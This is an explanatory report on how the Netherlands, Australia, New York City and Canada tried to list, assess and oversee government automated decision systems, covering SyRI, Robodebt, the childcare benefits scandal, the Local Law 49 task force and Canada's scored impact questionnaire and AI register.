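# How governments tried to list and assess their own automated decision systems, and what the record suggests for AI oversight

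## What governments set out to list, and why

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or gives officials a score, ranking or recommendation to use in making them. Tax offices, welfare agencies, police forces and school districts run such systems, and some have done so for decades. Since 2017, some cities, states and national governments have tried to find out which systems their own agencies use, publish the results as an inventory (or register), identify the systems that could do serious harm, and act on them.

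*Understanding algorithms* (2021), a study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits Dutch central government, defines an algorithm as "a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically". This definition covers a short chain of if-then rules as well as a neural network, so an algorithm does not have to involve artificial intelligence.

A fraud score is the most familiar example. The program checks people's records for indicators that officials believe go with fraud, such as a bank balance that has risen sharply within a year, or two benefit claimants who live together but are registered at different addresses. Each match adds points, with more for rarer indicators, and anyone whose total reaches a fixed cut-off is flagged for closer review. The Dutch state described its own system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), in roughly these terms in the lawsuit that led to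 The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). An official still makes the final decision, but only about the people the program has flagged.

Some programs match children to school places, a task that involves no suspicion of anyone. Families rank the schools they want, the city sets priorities (perhaps for siblings or near neighbours), and a lottery number breaks ties. In a common design, the program first tries each child at the family's first choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, and the others move on to their next choice. The rounds repeat until nobody moves, and the resulting assignments are the decision.

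A chatbot that answers questions about benefits is harder to classify. It makes no decisions, so on a strict reading it falls outside the definition. But if it wrongly tells someone that part-time workers can't claim, that person may never apply, and no official will see the case. Whether such a program belongs on a list depends on the wording of the rule, and New York City's task force was soon arguing over wording of that kind.

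### Why nobody had a list

In 2020 the Dutch auditors asked every ministry to name its most important predictive algorithms (what will happen next?) and prescriptive ones (what should we do?). Almost all the ministries, and the government's chief information officer, replied that they had no complete central list. Several ministries said the audit was their first step towards a realistic picture. The ministries reported 86 algorithms in total, 29 of which took decisions automatically, but they interpreted the question differently because they had no common definition.

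Purchasing adds to the problem. Many government algorithms come from outside suppliers, sometimes built into a larger IT system, so an office that buys case-management software can acquire a scoring rule without intending to. The supplier often owns the method and may want to protect it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded from what ministries sent it that most of the algorithms were simple, and that those that decided automatically did only routine work with no effect on private citizens. But the ministries chose what to report, and the auditors called the overview adequate but not comprehensive. It also left out local government. NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) relays a count by journalists at the national broadcaster NOS and its regional partners, who found towns using profiles to look for welfare fraud, predict crime and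 reach people in debt.

Members of the public were in an even worse position. The SyRI legislation required the government to announce each project in its official gazette, but not to tell people that it had processed their data, or even that it had filed a report marking them as a fraud risk. People who knew about the register of these reports could ask to see it.

### Three scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out how it worked. The welfare department took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared that with what the person had reported. Averaging gives wrong results when income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and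 claims benefits. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and correctly said so, and the program finds a discrepancy in each of those 13. The person then had to explain the discrepancies, often years later. Anyone who could not was treated as owing a debt, which the government took out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

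In this way the Commonwealth, Australia's national government, unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the Commonwealth admitted during the litigation that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, without giving a breakdown. He also quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

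The government knew that Robodebt existed and had legal advice that averaging alone could not support a debt, and an appeals tribunal had rejected the practice in numerous cases. A register entry would therefore have given the department no new information. At most, a plain public account of the averaging rule might have let outsiders spot the error sooner.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was also only partly about software. The benefit dates from 2005, and the tax authority both paid it and reclaimed it. While parliament was preparing the governing law, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, proposed a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The cabinet refused, arguing that with so many payments the benefits office had to work like a machine. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach that followed, a parent could lose the entitlement for a long period because of a shortcoming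 in their file, and a parent whom the office labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not repay in instalments. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on a few hundred families. By the end of 2025, the Dutch redress agency had recognised about 43,750 parents as victims. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, put their compensation at more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 each. The number recognised may differ somewhat from the number wronged. In a July letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior finance minister, acknowledged questions in parliament after press reports of possible overcompensation.

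On 17 December 2020, a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("unprecedented injustice"), the report of its inquiry into the scandal. The committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the legislature and the administrative courts along with the tax authority. Its remit did not include the blacklists or the risk profiles that used nationality, so the best-known report on the scandal contains little about an algorithm. The Data Protection Authority examined how the benefits office used nationality in choosing whom to check. The committee did find inadequate information management at every ministry where it did substantial research, and ministers could reconstruct only with great difficulty how their own officials had run the benefit. The Dutch algorithm register followed the scandal.

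SyRI had a statutory basis from January 2014, though the method was older. Several public bodies agreed on a project, usually in one neighbourhood, and pooled their files, which could hold up to 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and education. A processing agency replaced names with codes, ran the risk model, and restored the names of those who scored too high. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then removed false hits and filed a risk report on the rest. The Hague District Court knew of five projects since 2015, all in what the state called problem districts.

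How many people they touched is unknown. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer (2018) printed, the responsible state secretary, Tamara van Ark, reported that a project in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel had produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses for investigators. The government had since destroyed the data, as the law required, so nobody could reconstruct the procedure in full. (Accounts of SyRI often cite 113 files from Capelle, 62 of which showed no offence. Van Ark explained that officials had selected those files by another route.)

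On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court deprived the relevant provisions of binding effect. It found a risk that SyRI discriminated but could not check whether it did.

New York City began trying to list its automated decision systems in 2017, before the SyRI judgment, the parliamentary report on childcare benefits and the royal commission's findings on Robodebt, which all came between 2020 and 2023. Those later events made the demand for lists more widespread and urgent, but they did not start it.

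### From a list to a change

Every attempt since then has had to go through the same four steps. Officials list the systems they use, then classify each as risky or not. Risky systems trigger further duties, and officials assess them in depth. Finally, they repair, restrict or retire each assessed system, or leave it alone. A system missed at one step doesn't reach the next, so the losses compound. The figures in this table are invented.

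| Stage | Share that gets through | Risky systems remaining |
|---|---|---|
| In use | | 20 |
| Listed | 60% | 12 |
| Classified as risky | 75% | 9 |
| Fully assessed | two thirds | 6 |
| Changed as a result | half | 3 |

At least half of the systems that reached each step got through it, but only three in twenty got through all four (0.60 × 0.75 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.15). A complete inventory would raise that only from three to five if the later steps stayed the same. If officials managed 90% at every step, about thirteen in twenty would get through.

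Calculations like this have two limits. First, a system that comes through an assessment unchanged may not have needed changes, so the last share measures failure only where the assessment found a fault. Second, in practice nobody knows how many systems belong on the list, which was twenty in this example. Someone has to search for them independently to measure coverage, the share of those systems that actually appear on the list. The missing systems may not be a random sample either, since an agency with a secret risk model has more reason than most to leave it off.

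Agencies compile inventories of the systems they run. An inventory can show that a system exists, what it is for and who supplied it, but it is limited by what the agency knows and is willing to disclose.

An impact assessment examines a single system in more depth. The team that wants to use the system normally writes it beforehand, setting out whom the system could affect, how it could go wrong and what would limit the harm. The assessment can reveal a missing safeguard in time to add it, but it describes intentions and becomes outdated. The Dutch state had assessed the privacy effects of SyRI once, when it drew up the legislation, and argued that it did not need a new assessment for each project. The court could not accept this without further explanation, because the assessment was older than the European data protection rules then in force, and with only five projects it was hard to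 see why each could not have its own.

In an audit, an independent examiner inspects the system itself, with access to its data, code and records. Only an audit can show that a system behaves differently from what its owners say. But audits are slow. The Dutch auditors collected reports of 86 algorithms and tested three. Audits also depend on access, which the Dutch auditors had and the judges in the SyRI case did not. The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree but withheld the model, and the court said it could not tell whether the description was correct.

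### Should the list be public?

The Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that a minister who does not know which algorithms a department uses cannot deal with their risks in time. An internal list would meet that need, and the reasons to publish one concern people outside government. The Hague judges observed that it is difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report when nobody can verify how the model arrives at it. Outsiders may also catch problems that insiders overlook or prefer not to raise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments say on their websites where they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and open business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit such systems, so it evidently did not expect publication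 to be enough.

The objection Dutch officials pressed hardest was that disclosure would help people game the system. Van Ark told parliament that publishing SyRI's data sources and methods would reveal how it worked and let offenders adapt. This is partly right, since a claimant who knows the cut-off can stay just under it. But the risk of gaming is a reason to keep indicators and thresholds secret, not a system's existence or purpose. The legislature had also already published sample indicators when it made the law, including the ownership of several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood. The court did not insist on full disclosure. It left open the possibility that other legal safeguards might make up for a secret model, but found that the SyRI legislation had too few.

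Trade secrets raise a similar question of how much to publish. A supplier may have a fair claim to keep its source code secret, but a much weaker claim to hide the fact that a town uses its product. The auditors worried that secrecy can also keep information from the government, which then has to rely on what the supplier tells it to manage the system's risks.

Security is a reason to be careful about how much detail an entry gives. Naming a system's software version and databases could help an intruder, but giving only its purpose and the responsible office would help very little.

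Keeping a list also takes work, because someone has to find each system, describe it and keep the entry current. When a member of parliament asked for an annual report on SyRI, Van Ark declined, saying that the projects were few and seldom began and ended within one calendar year. With only five projects, that was a weak excuse. The objection to the work involved is stronger for a ministry with hundreds of small programs, most of them harmless. Agencies with the poorest records have the most searching to do.

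## New York City's task force, 2017 to 2019

New York City's first proposal would have required more than a list of systems. On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced Int. 1696, a bill covering agencies that use algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to the council's summary, quoted by Harihareswara (2017), a software consultant who welcomed the bill, these agencies would have to publish their source code. They would also have to run data sets submitted by the public and return the results. The second duty may have been more useful, since few people can read source code. A parent could have submitted data for an invented family to a scoring program, then changed only the address to see whether the score changed.

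Vacca was in his last term. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) reports that Vacca had been unable to answer constituents who asked about results that city programs had produced. Schwarz (2020), who testified for the New York Civil Liberties Union, also credits a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

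The committee's hearing on 16 October filled the room, and most speakers from the public supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill. They also feared that publication would expose city systems to attack and help people game them. According to Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, the administration also expected that publishing source code would breach its contracts with suppliers.

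During the autumn the council drafted a compromise that would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in city agencies, with its purpose and the decisions it was used for. For each system, the city would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or its reasons for withholding it. The draft also set up a task force to advise on policy, and by 7 December that was the only part left. The council passed the bill 47 to 0 on 11 December. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, so it became law automatically. The city code gives 11 January 2018 as the enactment date of the New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), better known as Local Law 49.

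### Six questions and twenty people

Local Law 49 required the task force to make recommendations on six matters:

1. which systems should fall under the procedures it proposed
2. how someone affected by a decision could get an explanation of it
3. how the city could tell whether a system bears disproportionately on people of a particular age, race, disability, immigration status or other protected characteristic
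4. what the city should do when such a system harms someone
5. how to publish enough about each system for the public to assess how it works and how the city uses it
6. whether it was feasible to archive systems and their data

The fifth would be impossible to carry out without a list, since nobody can publish information about each system without knowing which systems exist. The law also applied only to agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, which left out offices with elected heads.

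The mayor had 120 days to convene the task force, which then had 18 months to report. De Blasio announced the appointments on 16 May 2018, so the report was due in mid-November 2019. According to the final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), it had 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers. The chairs were city officials, led at the end by Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations. Six members worked for city agencies, including the police, education and children's services departments. The other eleven came from outside city government and included the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, several civil rights lawyers, the head of a technology industry group, and Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University.

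In January 2018 a coalition of advocates asked de Blasio not to appoint agencies facing lawsuits or public criticism over their systems. It named the police department and the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, but he appointed both. The AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019) includes a letter to Thamkittikasem in which Peter Koo, Vacca's successor at the technology committee, recalled the request.

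### The spreadsheet problem

The law defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force found this definition hard to work with. Its members wrote that, read literally, it might cover an employee who adds up figures in a spreadsheet or someone who searches the internet. Some members feared that such a broad definition would draw attention away from the tools the council had in mind and make any recommendation unworkable. Others preferred to keep it broad because a narrower definition could exclude systems that deserved scrutiny.

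A coalition of advocates and researchers had proposed its own definition in August 2018, covering any "software, system, or process that aims to aid or replace human decision making". It gave as examples the analysis of data to produce scores, predictions or recommendations for "decisions that impact human welfare". This definition was no narrower than the one in the law. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law group, preferred the coalition's wording because it thought the law's was too limited, while the city thought the law's was too broad.

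In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation*, Whittaker answered the spreadsheet objection by arguing that the context and purpose of use, rather than the kind of software, should guide the decision about what qualifies, and that spreadsheets could therefore qualify.

Suppose a children's services office oversees 400 families and can visit 40 a week. A clerk keeps a spreadsheet that gives each family three points for an earlier report of neglect, two for a missed appointment and one for every change of address in the past year. The clerk sorts by total, and inspectors visit the top 40. The law's definition covers this spreadsheet because a computer applies a scoring rule that helps officials decide whom to visit, and the coalition's definition covers it too. Now suppose the clerk uses the same functions to add up the inspectors' travel claims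 and pick out the largest for checking. Read literally, both definitions still apply, although few people would want this second spreadsheet on a public register. As Whittaker said, only the purpose distinguishes the two cases.

The law already contained a test of purpose. All six questions concerned systems that met its separate definition of an "agency automated decision system", one used for decisions on "rules, policies or actions implemented that impact the public". The travel claims would fall outside that definition, so the spreadsheet problem was smaller than the task force's example suggests. It was still real, because a spreadsheet of pothole complaints that sets the order of road repairs does affect the public, and a large city must have many like it.

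To deal with such cases, the coalition had proposed that agencies keep a public archive of the systems they included and those they left out, with reasons, and that anyone be able to challenge an exclusion. One example of a system that could be left out was "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae". By December 2019 the advocates had narrowed this to formulae that do not inform "significant policy determinations". The family ranking would still be included if choosing whom to inspect counts as significant.

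At a public forum in May 2019, the chairs announced a checklist for deciding whether a tool was covered. It repeated the statutory definition, and several members made clear to the audience that they had not agreed to it. The task force never agreed on another wording. Its report lists considerations for ranking systems by priority, including complexity, ease of explanation, use of machine learning, use of personal information, and the size and duration of the possible effects. The family spreadsheet uses no machine learning and is easy to explain, which would presumably lower its priority, but it also holds sensitive information and can lead to an inspector's visit, which would presumably raise it. The task force left the weighting of these considerations to a future city office and accepted that the framework might vary between agencies, so two departments could rank the same spreadsheet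 differently.

### Why no list arrived

On 4 April 2019, almost eleven months after the appointments, the technology committee questioned the chairs. Thamkittikasem testified that the task force was "not going to produce a list of algorithms in use by the city" and would only make recommendations. The chairs also acknowledged that members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any city systems.

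Members from outside government had been asking for this information for months. Albert Fox Cahn, who had sat in for one of them during 2018, later founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group. Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) testified at the hearing that the mayor's office had refused members' requests for information about systems already in use. The members wanted a comprehensive list, with enough background to show how each system affected New Yorkers. Cahn and O'Sullivan also complained that city staff set the agendas, and that the Jain Family Foundation, an outside body, had begun drafting the report before members objected and the city phased the foundation out.

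The law let task force members make recommendations, but not audit a system or compel an agency to hand over records. It also explicitly did not require any disclosure that would break other laws, interfere with police investigations or operations, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. The chair could exclude members from meetings where such information might come up. Thamkittikasem was right that the law did not require a list of systems, and the council had deleted that requirement in December 2017. But the law did not forbid a list, and according to Richardson, no official had said when the council deleted the requirement that listing systems would be outside the task force's remit. At the hearing, officials raised concerns about privacy and security, though a list of the systems' names and purposes need not have compromised either. Koo asked whether the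 city would supply a list voluntarily, and whether it could apply the anonymisation methods its data office already used.

Cahn later wrote that the data existed, in an article quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. He may be right about individual agencies, but there is no sign that the city had a complete central list of its automated systems, so someone would probably have had to compile one. Dutch ministries had no such list when auditors asked them a year later. The dispute over definition let officials say they did not know what to count, and without a list, the members designing rules to classify systems had no real ones on which to test a definition. The task force could have started with systems that any reading of the definition would cover, such as the program that matches pupils to high schools.

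That program would have been worth the effort. The AI Now Institute told the task force that an error in it had sent 144 students false rejections from a sought-after school. Families could appeal a placement only on set grounds, such as medical hardship, and a mistake by the system was not one of them. This one case bears directly on the law's second and fourth questions.

Later in 2019 the city partly relented. After working out a procedure for legal review, task force members looked at four example systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Schwarz told the council in January 2020 that the task force had examined no individual system, but the official report contradicts this. The report names the four departments but not the systems, so the public did not learn which systems members had seen.

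### The list AI Now made

A week after the hearing, on 11 April 2019, AI Now published its own list, based on press reports and public documents. The list covered child welfare, criminal justice, education, fire, housing, public benefits and public health, and included examples from other places. The police department's systems on the list included licence plate readers, facial recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring.

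This list was compiled quickly, which rebuts the claim that nobody could begin without an agreed definition. But such a list contains only information that is already public, and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund thought the police entries were probably incomplete. Getting more information could take years. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the task force about its request for police records on predictive policing. The department refused, the centre sued, and a court ordered disclosure a little over a year later. The police took almost another year to hand over some of the documents, and the centre still did not fully understand how the system worked.

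### Two reports

De Blasio released the official report on 19 November 2019. The shadow report, which Richardson edited for AI Now with contributors from a dozen organisations, followed on 4 December. It was written in anticipation of the official report and is not a formal review of it, so the two are best read as separate answers to the same six questions.

| Matter | New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force | Richardson |
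|---|---|---|
| Scope | The law's definition, with priorities for a new central office to set | The coalition's broad definition; agencies publish their exclusions and reasons |
| Public list | Agency reports, starting with the highest-priority systems, after legal and security review | Every system, by agency, online and on paper in public libraries |
| Source code | Agencies may report a description of it | Among the technical information to publish |
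| Explanations | Existing inquiry channels and a new online portal; no deadline | 20 days, or five business days for urgent matters such as benefits |
| Unequal effects | Internal assessments of selected systems, with some outside input | Impact assessments before purchase, open to public comment |
| Harm | Officials meet and draw up an action plan | The agency stops using the system if a manual process exists, and otherwise redesigns it; injured people can sue |
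| Suppliers | A topic for further review | No new contracts that prevent disclosure |
| Archiving | Old versions of published reports; the rest left open | Public records of changes to code and models |

The shadow report is far more specific, and an agency could act on much of it without new legislation. But its contributors did not have to win over the police department or find the money, and not every detail is sound. Its model test for discrimination suggests acting when a system selects members of a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more". This looks like a garbled version of a rule of thumb from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as a warning sign. If a program offers help to 50% of one group and 20% of another, the second rate is only two-fifths of the first, well below the employment rule's threshold.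 Taken literally, the shadow report's test would miss this disparity, because the rates differ by only three-fifths.

The official report is vague because the task force's members adopted the more general recommendation where they disagreed, as they stated openly. Some wanted the proposed central office to have enforcement powers, others did not, and the report recommends none. A critic told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms* (2019) that the report could have been written without a task force. That is true of most of the recommendations, but less true of the chapter on the members' disagreements, which is the most informative part.

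The two reports also differ over how the task force treated the public. Its website, which went live in November 2018, at first offered little beyond a description and a contact form. In a letter of 1 March 2019, published by the AI Now Institute (2019), advocates asked for an inclusive public process to begin without delay. Two forums followed, on 30 April and 30 May. The chairs ended the April forum half an hour early, after questions about the lack of public involvement. The official report gives a total of seven public meetings, but it lists two forums and six community sessions, which makes eight. Richardson objects that the city never advertised three of the summer sessions on the task force's website.

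The city defended both the process and the result. A spokesperson told PoliticsNY that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had backed the official report, and that staff had recorded every public comment and shared it with the members (*“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report*, 2019). The task force counted more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public, over a dozen full meetings and several dozen working sessions. A spokesman told Nextgov that Cahn had attended only three times and had misrepresented the facts. That may weaken Cahn's account of how the meetings ran, but his main complaint does not depend on his account, since the chairs confirmed at the April hearing that there would be no list. The official report did have broad support, but members had removed most of what they disagreed about from the text.

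### The algorithms officer

The official report's main recommendation was a central office to guide agencies, set priorities and receive their reports. To carry this out, de Blasio issued Executive Order 50 the day the report came out. It created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations, with a steering committee and a first report due on 1 December 2020. The order's stated purpose, which MuckRock quotes, was to create a central resource on algorithms for agencies and the public. Richardson dismissed the post as an attempt to look busy.

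Schwarz objected mainly to the order's broad exception for public safety, which he expected the police to interpret as widely as they could. A week after the order, Koo introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year, which became the starting point for the city's later reporting law. At first, the officer had no similar power to require reports. Greyerbiehl noted in February 2020 that the city had not yet set a budget for the post, and that the officer had no guarantee of getting a complete list of the systems to manage.

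## Canada's scored impact questionnaire and New Zealand's charter, 2018 to 2026

Canada began by assessing its automated decision systems rather than listing them. In March 2019, while New York's task force was still arguing over which systems to count, the Canadian government launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It required departments to fill in a questionnaire whenever they automated a decision about someone, and the score determined which safeguards applied. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019) announced the launch on 4 March. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive took effect on 1 April, and departments had a year to comply.

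### Whom the directive binds

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive applies when such a system contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, the directive covers a program that scores applicants or summarises their files for an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. It does not cover a program that turns away applicants under 18, provided a regulation clearly sets that age limit, because the program replaces no one's judgment. The guide also includes a chatbot that recommends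 a course of action to an officer, but not one that sends people to government web pages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the definition may also extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or make transactions.

This wording would have settled much of New York's argument about spreadsheets. It would probably cover a clerk's spreadsheet that ranks families for inspection, because somebody used judgment to set the points. Australia's Robodebt would have been a harder case, because the guide leaves out systems that merely automate calculations, and a department could have described income averaging that way.

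The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Armed Forces, national security systems or, because of the agency's own statute, the Canada Revenue Agency. Research projects and test versions are exempt, as is any system that a department built or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly changed since. The 2023 text also exempted officers who report to parliament, such as the auditor general and the privacy commissioner. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed ending that exemption, and the 2025 guide does not list these offices among the excluded institutions.

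At first the directive covered only services to people outside government, so it did not apply to a program that screened candidates for federal jobs. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to hiring, performance management and security screening from 25 April 2023. They also required departments to publish each assessment before launch, along with the findings of any expert review.

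The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a summary of each system's compliance before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly digest of these summaries. It also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a duty to record complaints and the occasions when staff overrode a system, and to use these records to correct faults. Since 2019 Canadian departments had been supposed to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for sensitive material, but the draft dropped this duty, as New York's council had in 2017. Officials argued that no other government source code was subject to such a rule.

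### How the questionnaire works

A project team completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version. As of May 2026, the form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Subjects |
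|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain it, whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, finances, how long effects last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, accuracy, bias |
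| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, and when |
| Mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The raw impact score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the form deducts 15% from the raw score before the level is set.

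Suppose a benefits office wants a program to sort disability claims, and its answers to the risk questions add up to 93 of 169 points. That is 55%, which puts the program at Level III. The office also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, which qualifies it for a 15% deduction. Its score falls to about 79 points (93 × 0.85), or 46.8%, and the program drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, the office would have received no deduction and the program would have stayed at Level III.

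The difference matters because the level determines most of what the department must do next. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and documentation of the system | Notice and documentation of the system |
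| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

At Level II, the benefits office does not need a second expert or its top official's signature, and it may let the program decide claims without a person. The department that gains from the lower level also answers the questions, and a generous answer about an audit trail or an appeals process could earn it the last mitigation point it needs for the deduction. On the current form, the deduction always moves a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between 87 and 99 points.

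An office could reach the same result by playing down the risks. If it took nine points off its original 93, it would have 84, or 49.7%, and be at Level II without any credit for mitigation. A team that believes in its project may do this sincerely, by regarding a serious effect as moderate. The instructions also tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but on risk questions it gives the team the lowest available risk score for not knowing the answer.

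The weights also have the odd effect that a system cannot reach Level III on the severity of its consequences alone. Data can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all the effects on people and the environment. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision but nothing in the other groups would have 60 points, or 35.5%, which is Level II. Few real systems would score like that, since a program with grave effects will usually hold personal data as well.

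Departments must be ready to supply evidence for their answers on request, and their legal and privacy staff take part in the assessment. Outside experts review only systems at Level II or above, so a team that wrongly scores its system at Level I can avoid the reviewers most likely to notice the error.

A risk score means little unless the reader knows which version of the form produced it. In an assessment of an immigration system, IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, recorded 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, received no deduction and arrived at Level II. In an assessment published by the Government of Canada, a program that sorts recalculations of employment insurance claims scored 30 points and came out at Level I, so it needed no expert review or public notice. In another Government of Canada assessment, a program with a similar task scored only 27 points but came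 out at Level II, presumably because the two teams used versions of the form with different maximums. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allowed 126 risk points rather than 169.

### How many assessments departments published

Departments were slow to start filling in the form. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The Secretariat's staff counted five in the third official review of the directive, completed before the 2023 amendments. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, attributed the low number to the exemption for older systems and to the pandemic, and thought many institutions might not have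 known about the directive. They also reported that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under it, although the rules allow financial penalties for individuals in severe cases.

The number of published assessments then rose. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported 18 in 2024, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August of that year. Departments have continued to publish them since, and the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition in the passport program.

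It is hard to say how many assessments there should be. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools on a list compiled by researchers had a public assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than the 22 assessments, so the two counts evidently differ in date or in what they include. The 4% is not a compliance rate, because the list may include tools that predate April 2020 or play no part in an administrative decision. Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the systems the directive covers, which the questionnaire was not designed to produce.

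### The federal register

On 28 November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI uses in federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced that it covered more than 400 systems at 42 institutions (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das and colleagues counted 409 in their study of the register. Each entry has fields for the system's name, description, main users, status, date, capabilities, data sources and results. It also has fields for the responsible institution, the developer or supplier, and any official collections of personal information the system uses.

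The Government of Canada (2025) describes the register as a "minimum viable product", an early version that staff assembled from existing records, such as published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests, rather than from a new search for systems. Some entries are incomplete. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government had promised a register with information on how each model was trained and what the department was doing about bias and privacy. But it had defined success as publishing a basic version from existing data, and it marked the commitment complete in December 2025.

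Even so, the register included much that the assessments had not. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, many of them tools for searching, summarising or drafting. Suppliers had developed 38% of the systems, including 46 from Microsoft. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in operation. The register includes the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind, and its system that searches billions of past records for fraudulent transactions. The border agency's name-matching tool helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system on the list. The register contains almost no information about how officers use the tool's matches.

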